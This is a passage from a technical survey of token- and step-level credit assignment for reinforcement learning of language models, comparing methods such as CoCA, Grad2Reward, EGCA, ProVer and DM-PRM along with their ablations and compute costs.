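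To find the relevant tokens, CoCA runs a frozen copy of the policy over the finished output twice, once with the original prompt and once with the criterion added. At each position it compares the two predictions for the next token, much as *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* does with an error message. After "Summer comes when", the policy might predict "Earth is closest" with the original prompt, but with the second criterion added it should predict something about a hemisphere leaning towards the sun.

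The measure of this shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_t$, which is 0 for identical predictions and at most about 0.69. The weight of token $t$ in an output of $T$ tokens is

$$\omega_t = \frac{T\,e^{\beta d_t}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_u}}$$

These weights average 1, so multiplying the budget by them changes how it is distributed but not its total. The table assumes that each criterion has a weight of 2 in its own sentence and 0.5 in the others. Sentence 2 then gets −0.33 from the failed criterion and +0.08 from each of the other two. By default, CoCA spreads only the two largest budgets this way and divides the rest evenly, which loses little accuracy.

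The setting $\beta$ controls how concentrated the credit is, and is 5 for medicine and 3 for science. Because the divergence has a maximum, the most relevant token can get at most 32 times the weight of the least relevant in medicine, and 8 times in science. Every token therefore gets some share of every budget, which isn't the case with a stated mark.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on medical and scientific questions. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 55.3 before training to 60.3 with RaR and 64.5 with CoCA. gpt-oss-120b supplied both the training verdicts and the benchmark scores, but when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rescored the same outputs, CoCA's lead over RaR shrank only from 4.2 to 3.4 points. With Olmo3-7B as the policy, the lead was only 1.3 points.

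Their ablation is a stricter test of placement than any for RELC, Text2Grad or CAPO, because each output has the same average advantage in every version.

| How the credit is spread | Average score |
|---|---|
| By each criterion's own relevance | 64.5 |
| By relevance averaged over the selected criteria | 61.7 |
| Evenly | 60.3 |
| By relevance, then shuffled among the tokens | 53.1 |

Spreading the budgets evenly lets opposing ones cancel, which makes the updates smaller, so it would be an imperfect control on its own. Shuffling keeps the same token advantages and only moves them. It left the policy worse than before training, so the larger updates can't explain CoCA's gain.

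The result depends heavily on how CoCA measures relevance. With one version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, the average was 59.2, lower than with even spreading. Using only the change in the probability of the token actually written gave an average of 54.2.

### Reading the judge's gradient

A third option is to work backwards from the verdict. In *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads an output $o$ and one criterion $c$, and generates a single verdict $z$, true or false. Inside the judge, each token of the output is a list of numbers, its *embedding* $e_t$. A backward pass through the judge shows how sensitive the verdict is to each embedding:

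$$g_t = \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, o, c), \qquad b_t = g_t^\top e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{b_u/\tau}}$$

The score $b_t$ estimates how much the verdict's log-probability would fall if the token's embedding were zero. It assumes that the judge responds in a straight line over this whole change, which is a rough approximation for a neural network. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares $\alpha_t$ are. Because the shares add up to 1, they divide the criterion's reward without changing its total:

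$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{k:\,z_k=\text{true}} w_k\,\alpha_{k,t}}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. Training then uses each token's undiscounted return, normalized over all tokens in the group as in CAPO.

The sum includes only the criteria the judge finds true, so the failed criterion marks no text in the essay. Suppose the two successful criteria each place their 0.33 on the last word of the relevant sentence, and the rewards in the other answers follow the same pattern. The returns are then 0.67 in sentence 1 and 0.33 in the other two. The group's mean is also 0.33, so the false sentence and the true one after it both get a weight of 0.

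Returns also fall towards the end of an answer, whatever its quality. If all answers in a group were equally good and their rewards were evenly spread, the first half of each answer would still get positive advantages and the second half negative ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Grad2Reward with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on two medical and two scientific test sets. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, and a separate, stronger model graded the results. Grad2Reward beat GRPO with a single score in all 12 combinations of model and test set, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. RuscaRL, which uses the rubric to guide the policy's attempts during training, beat Grad2Reward in two of them. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the Qwen policy's average only from 44.6 to 45.3.

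The ablation replaces $b_t$ with the size of the gradient, measured in two ways. These two versions averaged 41.3 and 41.9, compared with 41.7 for GRPO and 44.6 for the full method. The paper's table makes both versions look much better than GRPO because its GRPO row repeats the scores of the untrained model. Both versions divide the same reward as the full method, so the full method's higher score is good evidence that dividing the reward isn't enough and that where it goes matters.

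### Stated and inferred locations

People can easily check a verdict's location when the judge states it. Two of SRaR's developers independently judged 664 rubric items and agreed with the judge on 89.3 percent of the verdicts. When the developers and the judge both named a step, they named the same one 80.7 percent of the time. When rerun on the same solution, the judge chose the same step 99.7 percent of the time. Its disagreements with people are therefore mostly systematic, so voting can't remove most of them.

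Inferred locations can single out individual words, and they don't require numbered steps or quotes that a program has to find in the text. Grad2Reward needs access to the judge's parameters, so the judge can't be a model available only through a company's servers. CoCA doesn't need that access because it gets its locations from the policy's own predictions.

The inferred methods measure influence, but a word can influence a verdict without being at fault. If a judge is biased towards confident phrasing, the gradient may credit that phrasing because it affected the verdict, even if it doesn't deserve credit. If the judge states the location instead, it may name a plausible step that had little to do with its decision.

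Checking inferred locations also requires separate labels. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra mark the relevant words for 1,000 criterion-output pairs, and reviewed 200 by hand. The marked words had a higher average divergence than the rest in 98.8 percent of pairs, but their average was at least twice as high in only 47.0 percent of the medical pairs and 61.6 percent of the scientific ones. Even a twofold difference may have little effect on training. With $\beta = 5$, a token with a divergence of 0.10 gets only 1.28 times the weight of one with 0.05.

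They also prove that CoCA puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than spreading credit evenly would, if $\beta < 8\Delta/b^2$. Here $\Delta$ is the average divergence of relevant tokens minus that of irrelevant ones, and $b$ is the range from the lowest divergence to the highest. The 98.8 percent result shows that $\Delta$ is usually positive, but not that it is large enough to meet this condition. With $\beta = 5$ and $b = 0.5$, $\Delta$ would have to exceed about 0.16.

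### When the fault is something missing

Many criteria fail because the output leaves something out, so there are no faulty words to mark. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, 90.2 percent of the weight rewards an output for containing something, and only 8.6 percent penalizes errors or unwanted content.

A failed criterion of this kind can still be traced to specific words if the output gives wrong information instead. *Beyond Omission* (2026) records omissions and wrong information separately. In one example, a user's files have suddenly become unreadable. The model's Bengali answer omits the advice to disconnect the computer and also recommends something that could destroy evidence. A penalty can be placed only on the recommendation, because the omitted advice has no words in the answer.

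Replacing sentence 2 with "Earth takes a year to go round the sun" turns the essay's error into an omission. The new sentence is true, but the second criterion still fails.

SRaR's judge can mark no step as relevant. The advantage formula covers only numbered steps, so the verdict would presumably affect no tokens. If the judge instead picks the nearest step, a true sentence gets the −1.

CoCA has to assign the −0.17 somewhere in the response. Most of it should fall where the criterion would have led the policy to write something else, perhaps at the start of the new sentence 2. That is reasonable because the policy could have begun the missing explanation there, but the penalty still makes a true sentence less likely.

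As before, Grad2Reward marks nothing unless the rubric describes the omission as a fault. If a criterion with a negative weight reads "fails to explain why summer comes", the judge finds it true. The shares must still add up to 1, so the whole penalty is divided among words that are present. Negative wording is more useful for a false claim. If the criterion reads "says that summer comes when Earth is closest to the sun", the penalty could fall on the original sentence 2.

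A trained locator has similar trouble. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a small model to score each token's relevance to a criterion. When an answer that had to begin with "My Answer:" began with "Answer:" instead, the relevance scores collapsed across the whole output. The method then subtracts the output's mean score from each token's score and divides by the output's standard deviation. Unless the scores are exactly equal, this stretches tiny, possibly meaningless differences to the same scale as a clear signal.

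In all three main methods, the policy learns to supply missing content mainly from outputs that include it. Two of the other essay answers explain why summer comes, and those explanations earn credit. If no answer in the group contained one, the criterion would provide no signal under any method. When some answers do, localized credit seems to help. On medical questions, Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained with CoCA met 46.3 percent of the criteria that the untrained model had failed, compared with 36.7 percent for one trained with RaR. These figures combine omissions with errors.

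These methods all depend on the judge noticing when required content is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes "omission blindness" in judges of clinical notes. *MetaRubric* (2026) studies "vacuous credit", which a judge gives for a criterion when the required content is absent. If a judge gave such credit, CoCA and Grad2Reward would divide the reward among words that don't contain the content, and SRaR would reward whichever step the judge named.

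## Checking the critic's mark before training on it

If a judge credits an essay with content it doesn't contain, no outside test exposes the mistake. In code and agent tasks, researchers can test a judgment by running the program, or by returning the agent to an earlier point in its task and letting it continue from there. Some training methods use the result to find the error, while others use it to check an error location that a model has proposed.

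### Where a program first goes wrong

Text2Grad's critic looks for bugs by reading the program. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, run the faulty program alongside a correct one and look for the point where their executions diverge. Their method, EGCA, needs a correct reference solution for every training problem. A helper model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reads the reference and adds constraints on the algorithm, such as the permitted data structures, to the policy's prompt. The policy writes 16 programs per problem, and EGCA treats each one according to how it fails.

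| Result | Share of programs | Tokens that get the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 45% | All, equally |
| Breaks a constraint or differs too much in structure from the reference | 12% | All, equally |
| Doesn't compile, or crashes | 8% | Those at the reported error |
| Runs but fails a test | 35% | Those where it first diverges from the reference |

For a program that runs but fails, EGCA takes the first test it fails and gives the same input to the reference. It divides the execution into blocks, about 12 on average, and records the program's state after each. With $S_k$ for the state after block $k$, the first divergence is

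$$k^* = \min\{k : S_k \neq S_k^{\text{ref}}\}$$

Two programs rarely line up block by block, so the helper model compares the two records and picks the block. If the block has $n$ tokens and the program's GRPO advantage is $A$, each token in the block gets $A/n$ and every other token in the program gets 0.

In the paper's example, the policy must write a program that finds the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list, and it writes `>=` where it needs `>`. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5, the program returns 4 instead of 3. It matches the reference solution until it compares the second 3 with the first. It then counts this pair as increasing and stores a length of 3, while the reference keeps 2. The code after that point is correct but uses a wrong number, as in steps 4 and 5 of the pencil solution, so EGCA masks the later tokens. The drawback is that a separate bug further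 down goes unpenalized until the policy has fixed the earlier one.

The formula can reinforce a bug, a flaw that Kumar and colleagues don't discuss. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a failing program can still have a positive advantage. A program with `>=` works on any list without repeated numbers, so it might pass 9 tests out of 10 in a group that averages 5. Its advantage is then +0.4, and EGCA puts all of it on the comparison, which makes the bug more likely.

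The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, for a policy with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| EGCA, advantage on a random block | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| EGCA, last divergence | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| EGCA, first divergence | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| EGCA with a 1.5-billion-parameter helper | 78.9 | 66.1 |
| EGCA with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as helper | 83.7 | 67.8 |

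The gain of 3.1 points over GRPO on HumanEval amounts to about five of the 164 problems, and the paper doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The GRPO run also lacked the constraints in its prompt. The random block is therefore a better control for placement than GRPO, and the first divergence beats it by 2.5 and 1.8 points.

Kumar and colleagues stress that EGCA has no learned verifier, but its results depend on the helper. With the smallest helper, EGCA did no better than GRPO, so the execution records were of little use without a capable model to read them. They also argue that the policy isn't just copying the helper, because the policy trained with the smallest helper scored 78.9 on HumanEval, while that helper scores only 70.7 when writing programs itself. But the policy already scored 78.6 before training, and the default helper scores 84.8, higher than the policy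 it helped to train. A better argument is that using a teacher model's critique directly as the reward brought the policy to only 76.3, so the helper's opinion alone was not enough.

### Marks from a crash or a click

EGCA suits short functions with known solutions. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to repair bugs in real software projects and locates faults without comparing against a reference. When a patch fails a test, Li and colleagues take the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the failure occurred, and label any edited lines that appear in it as harmful. Of 9,248 labels for failing patches, 62 percent came directly from a stack trace and 27 percent from a looser match with whole functions. The other 11 percent were uniform labels for patches that didn't apply. A second model learns from these labels to rank edits, then divides the reward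 for the whole patch among the edits. A stack trace shows where the failure surfaced, which may be far from its cause, and Li and colleagues call the labels noisy. In their experiments, most of the gain in accuracy came from the reward for the whole patch.

A failure in an interactive web page is even harder to locate. If a button does nothing when clicked, the responsible code may be missing, in which case no part of the trace is at fault. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore traces only the actions that worked and uses the functions they called to redistribute the page's advantage. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* does try to locate failures, but it marks more than the code that looks responsible. It also includes the enclosing functions, event handlers and variables connected to that code, and this "supporting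 context" gets a smaller factor than the quoted passage.

### Continuing an agent's task from two points

Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. Shah cites a benchmark, Who&When, on which language models asked to name the responsible step were right about 14 percent of the time. To find that step, Shah proposes changing a step, rerunning the agent from there and measuring how the outcomes shift.

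Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method, ProVer, on the same idea. The policy attempts each task eight times. If between one and three attempts succeed, a judge (GPT-5.4 mini) reads the shortest successful one and searches the failed ones for a mistake that several of them share. It then proposes a segment of at most four turns in which the successful attempt solved or avoided that problem. ProVer restores the task to the moment before the segment and lets the current policy finish it eight times, then does the same from the moment after. With $K$ continuations from each point and final rewards $R$ of 0 or 1, the credit is

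$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{after}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the task is to put a hot cup in a cabinet, and two of the eight attempts succeed. ProVer's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the successful attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the failed ones get −0.25. In one successful attempt, the judge proposes a segment made up of the turns in which the agent finds the cup and heats it. The policy succeeds in 2 of 8 continuations that start before the segment and 6 of 8 that start after it, so $\hat\Delta$ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The tokens in the segment get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the attempt keeps 0.75.

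If the results had been reversed, with 6 successes before and 2 after, $\hat\Delta$ would be −0.5 and ProVer would discard it. The segment would still get 0.75, even though it made success less likely. Every token in a failed attempt keeps −0.25. ProVer therefore singles out good decisions but penalizes bad ones only as ordinary GRPO does.

Discarding negative estimates also introduces a bias. If the true success rates are $p$ before the segment and $q$ after it, the variance of the estimate is

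$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{K}$$

With rates of 0.25 and 0.75 and eight continuations each, the standard error is about 0.22, so a measured difference of 0.5 could easily be a true difference of 0.3 or 0.7. A useless segment, with a success rate of 25 percent on both sides, would get a positive estimate 39 percent of the time by luck alone, and its average bonus would be about 0.08. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The judge's proposals do much better than randomly chosen segments, at least on search questions, where 62.5 percent had a positive estimate compared with 19.5 percent.

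The experiments covered ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator), WebShop (a simulated online store) and SearchQA (questions that require searching Wikipedia). ProVer raised the average success rate from 54.1 to 59.4 percent with Qwen3.5-2B and from 60.1 to 64.4 with Qwen3.5-4B. The larger model also has the fuller set of controls:

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
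|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| Random segment, tested by continuation | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| CriticSearch, model's labels used untested | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

Using the extra runs for more ordinary attempts didn't improve results, and neither did testing random segments. The judge's choice of segment is therefore essential to ProVer. The evidence for the test is less direct because it comes from a comparison with CriticSearch, which uses the same language model but differs in other ways. CriticSearch labels individual actions in all eight attempts, penalizes the bad ones, and gives its labels only a quarter of the weight in the final advantage. A stricter control would give the judge's proposed segment a fixed bonus without testing it. The paper's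 error margins come from repeated evaluations, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

For the 4B model, the policy generated 2.4 percent more tokens on ALFWorld, 11.6 percent more on WebShop and 16.8 percent more on SearchQA. The ALFWorld figure is low partly because ProVer skips tasks that the policy already solves at least half the time. The 2B model needed more testing on ALFWorld. GRPO had to make 11 or 12 attempts per task instead of 8 to match that number of runs, although a continuation is shorter than a full attempt.

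### Testing a suspected mistake

Continuing from a replacement action can also test whether the critic marked a real error. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from failed attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them along with the original. If the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent continues from the alternative on its own. The two actions become a training pair for direct preference optimization only if the agent then completes the task.

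This raised accuracy on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 35.9 to 49.5 percent using 671 pairs. Without the test, accuracy reached only 43.6 percent, even with 4,126 pairs. Testing alternatives without using the scores to choose among steps gave 48.5 percent with 1,967 pairs. Here the scores mainly reduce the work needed, whereas ProVer fails with random segments because it tests only one segment per group.

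Success after an alternative action doesn't prove that the original action was wrong, because the agent might also have succeeded on a second try with the same action. If its chance of success from that point were 20 percent whatever it did, at least one of five alternatives would succeed 67 percent of the time. Rerunning the original action controls for this. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) included this control when testing alternatives on 30 failed ALFWorld attempts. At positions chosen by two of the scoring methods, the selected alternatives succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than a rerun of the original action, with an uncertainty interval from 0.6 to 20.6. Choosing positions at random gave success rates 3.3 points lower than using those scores, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

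### Adding the mark without a test

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, skip the continuations. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial *decision model*, Jev 1.13, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. It reads the log of a finished attempt and estimates, for every step, the probability $p$ that the step made progress. The last line of the log reveals whether the attempt succeeded. The new advantage is

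$$A' = A + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities over all attempts at the task, and $w$ is a weight. With a mean of 0.15, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of 1, a step with a probability of 0.45 gains 1.5 and a step with 0.05 loses 0.5. DM-PRM therefore does penalize individual steps, unlike ProVer.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO. The last two already compute step-level credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. The table shows success rates in percent before and after adding DM-PRM.

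| Base method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

The gains over GRPO are much larger than ProVer's, but they don't show that testing the critic's marks is unnecessary, because the policies are different and GRPO left far more room for improvement here. On WebShop, about 91 percent of the evaluation goals also appear in training. On goals kept out of training, success rose from 69.2 percent with GRPO to 77.0 percent, in one run of each method.

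One clear advantage of an untested mark is that it works even when every attempt at a task fails. In the first round of training, every attempt failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. GRPO learns almost nothing from a group of failed attempts and ProVer skips it, but the decision model can still distinguish a step that opened the right cupboard from one that did nothing.

The content of the marks matters too. When Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule that credited any valid, non-repeated action that had an effect, the policy learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 rounds it succeeded on 11.4 percent of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1 percent for GRPO and 72.1 percent for DM-PRM. But some of the decision model's advantage may come from its instructions. In the ALFWorld question, it is instructed to approve of visiting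 places the agent hasn't searched, which is a good strategy for that simulator and is what the trained agents do.

In a pilot run on WebShop, marks that were mostly right still misled training. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases had an average probability of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. Training on these numbers taught the agent to search more and buy less. Within three rounds, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts, although no attempt can succeed without one. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, so a good purchase is measured against bad purchases rather than searches. Using continuations would have given less credit to another search unless it made a correct purchase more likely.

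### When a test is possible

Testing a mark by continuation requires a reliable measure of success and a way to return to the point before the marked step. Unit tests and known answers provide the measure for code and mathematics, and returning to an earlier point in a text only requires giving the policy the same text again. For an agent, the environment must also be restored, and *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes that the saved state must reproduce it exactly. Simulators allow this, but a live website may have changed, and an agent can't undo sending an email. To limit computation, the paper's method replays only some decisions, chosen to fit a budget, and uses the results to correct a model's predictions of credit.

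The policy also has to succeed sometimes. If all eight continuations from before a step fail, and so do all eight from after it, the estimate is 0 whether the step was sensible or disastrous. Early in training, or on very hard tasks, most of the compute used for testing would go to such cases. Tests are most practical when attempts are short, the policy already succeeds fairly often, and a model has narrowed the search to one or two places.

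Even then, a few continuations can identify only large effects. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang measured the same 172 ALFWorld steps twice, comparing the action taken with four alternatives. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.24 when the first set used one continuation per action and the second used 16. It rose to 0.44 when the first set used three continuations, 0.62 with eight and 0.74 with 16. The correlation between the rankings of the steps reached only 0.33, and even with 16 continuations, a cautious test could distinguish just 3 of the 172 effects from zero. Eight continuations can therefore identify a decisive step fairly often, but they don't reliably show which of two ordinary steps was better.

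This noise can feed back into training. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) found that when a policy rarely tries an action and happens to succeed, methods like GiGPO can give that action far too much credit. Its remedy is to shrink estimates based on few attempts. ProVer could similarly give a smaller bonus when the estimate could be due to chance.

There is no comparable test for translations, summaries, essays or medical advice. The policy could finish a summary eight times from before a doubtful sentence and eight times from after it, but a model would then have to score all 16 summaries, and its mistakes would affect the result. Checking a claim against the document it is based on takes less work and is more direct. Some of the methods in Zhang's survey have a language model predict how an attempt would have gone with a different step, without running anything.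 This extends the comparison to tasks that can't be replayed, but the prediction is another model's judgment and needs checking as much as the original mark did.

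## Whether dense rewards save samples, tokens and compute

ProVer uses extra attempts to test its marks, and every critic uses compute to read the policy's outputs. Whether *dense rewards*, which give different parts of an output different credit, save enough to justify this depends on the measure of efficiency. Papers may count training outputs, updates, generated tokens, total compute or critic calls. *Sample efficiency* refers only to the number of training outputs. Critic calls matter most when the critic runs on another company's servers and each call costs money.

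A method can easily do better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose outputs are 1,000 tokens long and GRPO needs 10,000 of them to reach some accuracy. A dense method needs only 4,000, but it cuts each output into six equal segments and has the policy write four continuations from each of the five cuts. Continuations average 500 tokens, so each output needs 10,000 extra tokens, and the dense method generates 44 million tokens in total, compared with GRPO's 10 million. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a paper on ending agents' attempts early, estimates compute with the standard rule that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes, and $6N$ for each token it trains on.

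| Measure | GRPO | Dense method |
|---|---|---|
| Training outputs | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Updates, at 100 outputs each | 100 | 40 |
| Generated tokens | 10 million | 44 million |
| Compute, relative to GRPO | 1 | 1.4 |

The dense method improves 2.5 times as much per output, but it generates 4.4 times as many tokens. The difference in compute is smaller because the policy doesn't train on the continuations.

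### Continuations at equal cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, using 1,668 training runs. They trained six Qwen and Llama models of at most 4 billion parameters each, mostly on competition problems from the MATH dataset that have numeric answers. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study.

To compute their main dense reward, they cut each solution at five fixed positions. The policy writes continuations from each cut, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from there. A segment's credit is the change in this estimate from its start to its end, and they add it to the GRPO advantage. For example, if three of four continuations succeed from the start of a segment but only one of four from its end, the segment's tokens have 0.5 subtracted from their advantage.

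With four continuations per cut, continuations made up 91 percent of all generated tokens, the same share as in the invented budget. On a budget of 12.25 million tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B made 584 updates with GRPO and 50 with the dense reward, which finished 14.3 percentage points behind GRPO. The researchers repeated the comparison with twelve new random seeds and also tried fewer continuations. The table shows the difference in accuracy from GRPO, in percentage points.

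| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

All three methods beat GRPO when compared at an equal number of updates. They trail GRPO by less at equal training time than at equal tokens, because GPUs can generate many continuations at once. With the same number of tokens, training took 0.14 hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 hours with GRPO, so the equal-time comparison between them covers only about the first third of GRPO's run.

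A separate study allowed longer solutions and gave each dense method as much time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget. With four continuations per cut, the policy scored 3.3 points below GRPO. With one, it scored 1.1 points below, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Training on the continuations instead of discarding them left the policy 5.2 points behind GRPO, because the updates took much longer. A variant modeled on VinePPO, an earlier method that computes advantages from continuations, scored 1.1 points below GRPO. The original VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, but it used nine continuations at every reasoning step and a different training recipe. Singh and colleagues adapted the published methods to their own setup, so their result doesn't rule out a gain with the original methods.

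Even dense credit's lead after the same number of updates depends on the training settings. In an experiment with a higher learning rate, dense credit with a small weight came within 3 points of GRPO after equal updates, and with a large weight it scored 12.4 points lower. By an independent estimate, the dense credit still pointed in nearly the right direction, so the policy had probably over-optimized a good signal.

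Singh and colleagues also tried a learned value function, which needs no continuations. It predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations, and they refitted it at every update. At equal tokens, the version that credits each segment with the change in predicted success finished 0.4 points behind GRPO, and the version that subtracts the prediction from the final reward finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the value function lengthened training by almost a quarter, so at equal training time the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

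The value function's predictions were also poor. Before training, their average squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.076 for always guessing the mean and 0.010 for estimates from four continuations. The study therefore tested an accurate source of credit that needs a lot of compute and a less accurate one that needs little. A good critic could use less compute than the continuations and be more accurate than this value function.

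### Choosing problems instead

The same study tested a different way to use compute, by avoiding problems where a group's solutions are likely to be all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO no signal. If the policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, eight attempts all fail 43 percent of the time. If it solves the problem half the time, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore drew 24 candidate problems for each update, predicted the policy's success rate on each, and trained on the six with rates closest to one half plus two random ones. The policy must read the candidates but generates no extra tokens.

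With the same number of tokens, this filter raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 1.7 points and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.8. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing randomly from the same candidates did not reproduce these gains. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same kind of problems. The filter mostly helped when the policy was likely to fail on more than half of the candidates, so aiming for one half selected easier problems.

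The filter mainly helped early in training. On both models, GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the filter without selecting any problems. Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare training methods at equal token counts and GPU-hours, and should report how they tuned the baseline.

### What a critic adds to the cost of a batch

The study tests dense credit in general, not error-marking critics. Its 14-point loss comes from the computation needed to generate continuations, which a critic such as BALTO's or CAPO's doesn't need. A critic can also contribute knowledge the policy lacks, while continuations rely on the policy's own ability and the same answer check GRPO uses.

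Tests of whether dense rewards are more efficient also need to count all the samples, tokens and compute used. RELC still beat PPO at equal compute, but Text2Grad's longer training steps may offset some of the gain from its faster convergence. Researchers should also check whether a higher learning rate would give the same speed-up without a critic.

Model sizes and token counts are enough to roughly estimate the critic's compute. In this example, the policy and critic have 8 billion parameters each, and a batch contains 64 outputs of 1,000 tokens each. For each output, the critic processes the output and 1,000 tokens of instructions and source material, then generates 300 tokens of marks.

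| Work | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the outputs | 64,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Policy trains on them | 64,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Critic reads | 128,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Critic writes | 19,200 | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The critic processes 2.3 times as many tokens as the policy generates, and adds 58 percent to the compute for the batch. To break even, it has to bring the policy to the same quality with about 37 percent fewer outputs. In general, the added share is

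$$\frac{N_c\,(p + L + w)}{4NL}$$

where $N_c$ and $N$ are the numbers of parameters in the critic and policy, $L$ is the length of an output, and $p$ and $w$ are the additional tokens the critic reads and the tokens it writes.

Critic size makes the biggest difference. At these lengths, a critic with 72 billion parameters, like one of CAPO's, would need almost six times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter policy it trains. BALTO's critic has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so this critic would add 22 percent to the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter policy.

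A critic adds proportionally less compute when outputs are longer, because its instructions make up less of what it reads. A critic of the policy's size adds 188 percent with 200-token outputs, but about 26 percent with outputs of about 23,000 tokens, the average Zhang reports for DeepSeek-R1's solutions on a recent mathematics competition. For comparison, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes a pass by a reference model in its compute estimate for GRPO. That pass takes as much compute as having a critic of the same size read the outputs without instructions.

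The share of the policy's compute that goes to generation also varies. It is a quarter in this example but 89 percent in *Divergent Paths*, partly because that paper's GRPO training discards every group whose outputs all get the same reward. A critic that can find useful differences in those groups also adds the compute needed to train on them.

Waiting time depends on more than the number of operations, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one after another. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges on the same 50 responses and 385 criteria. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts took 492 seconds of judge time, while a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 31. The larger model is less than five times the size of the smaller one, so most of the remaining saving probably comes from not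 writing out verdicts. A critic that rereads the text for every step would lose some of this advantage. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists such repeated passes among the reasons that step-level reward models can require a lot of compute.

Running the critic while the policy is still writing other outputs can also shorten the wait, though it doesn't reduce the compute. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques, which have to be scored during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a training step took 156 seconds without this scoring, 289 seconds when scoring waited for generation to finish, and 196 seconds when the two overlapped.

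### Why marks can save outputs

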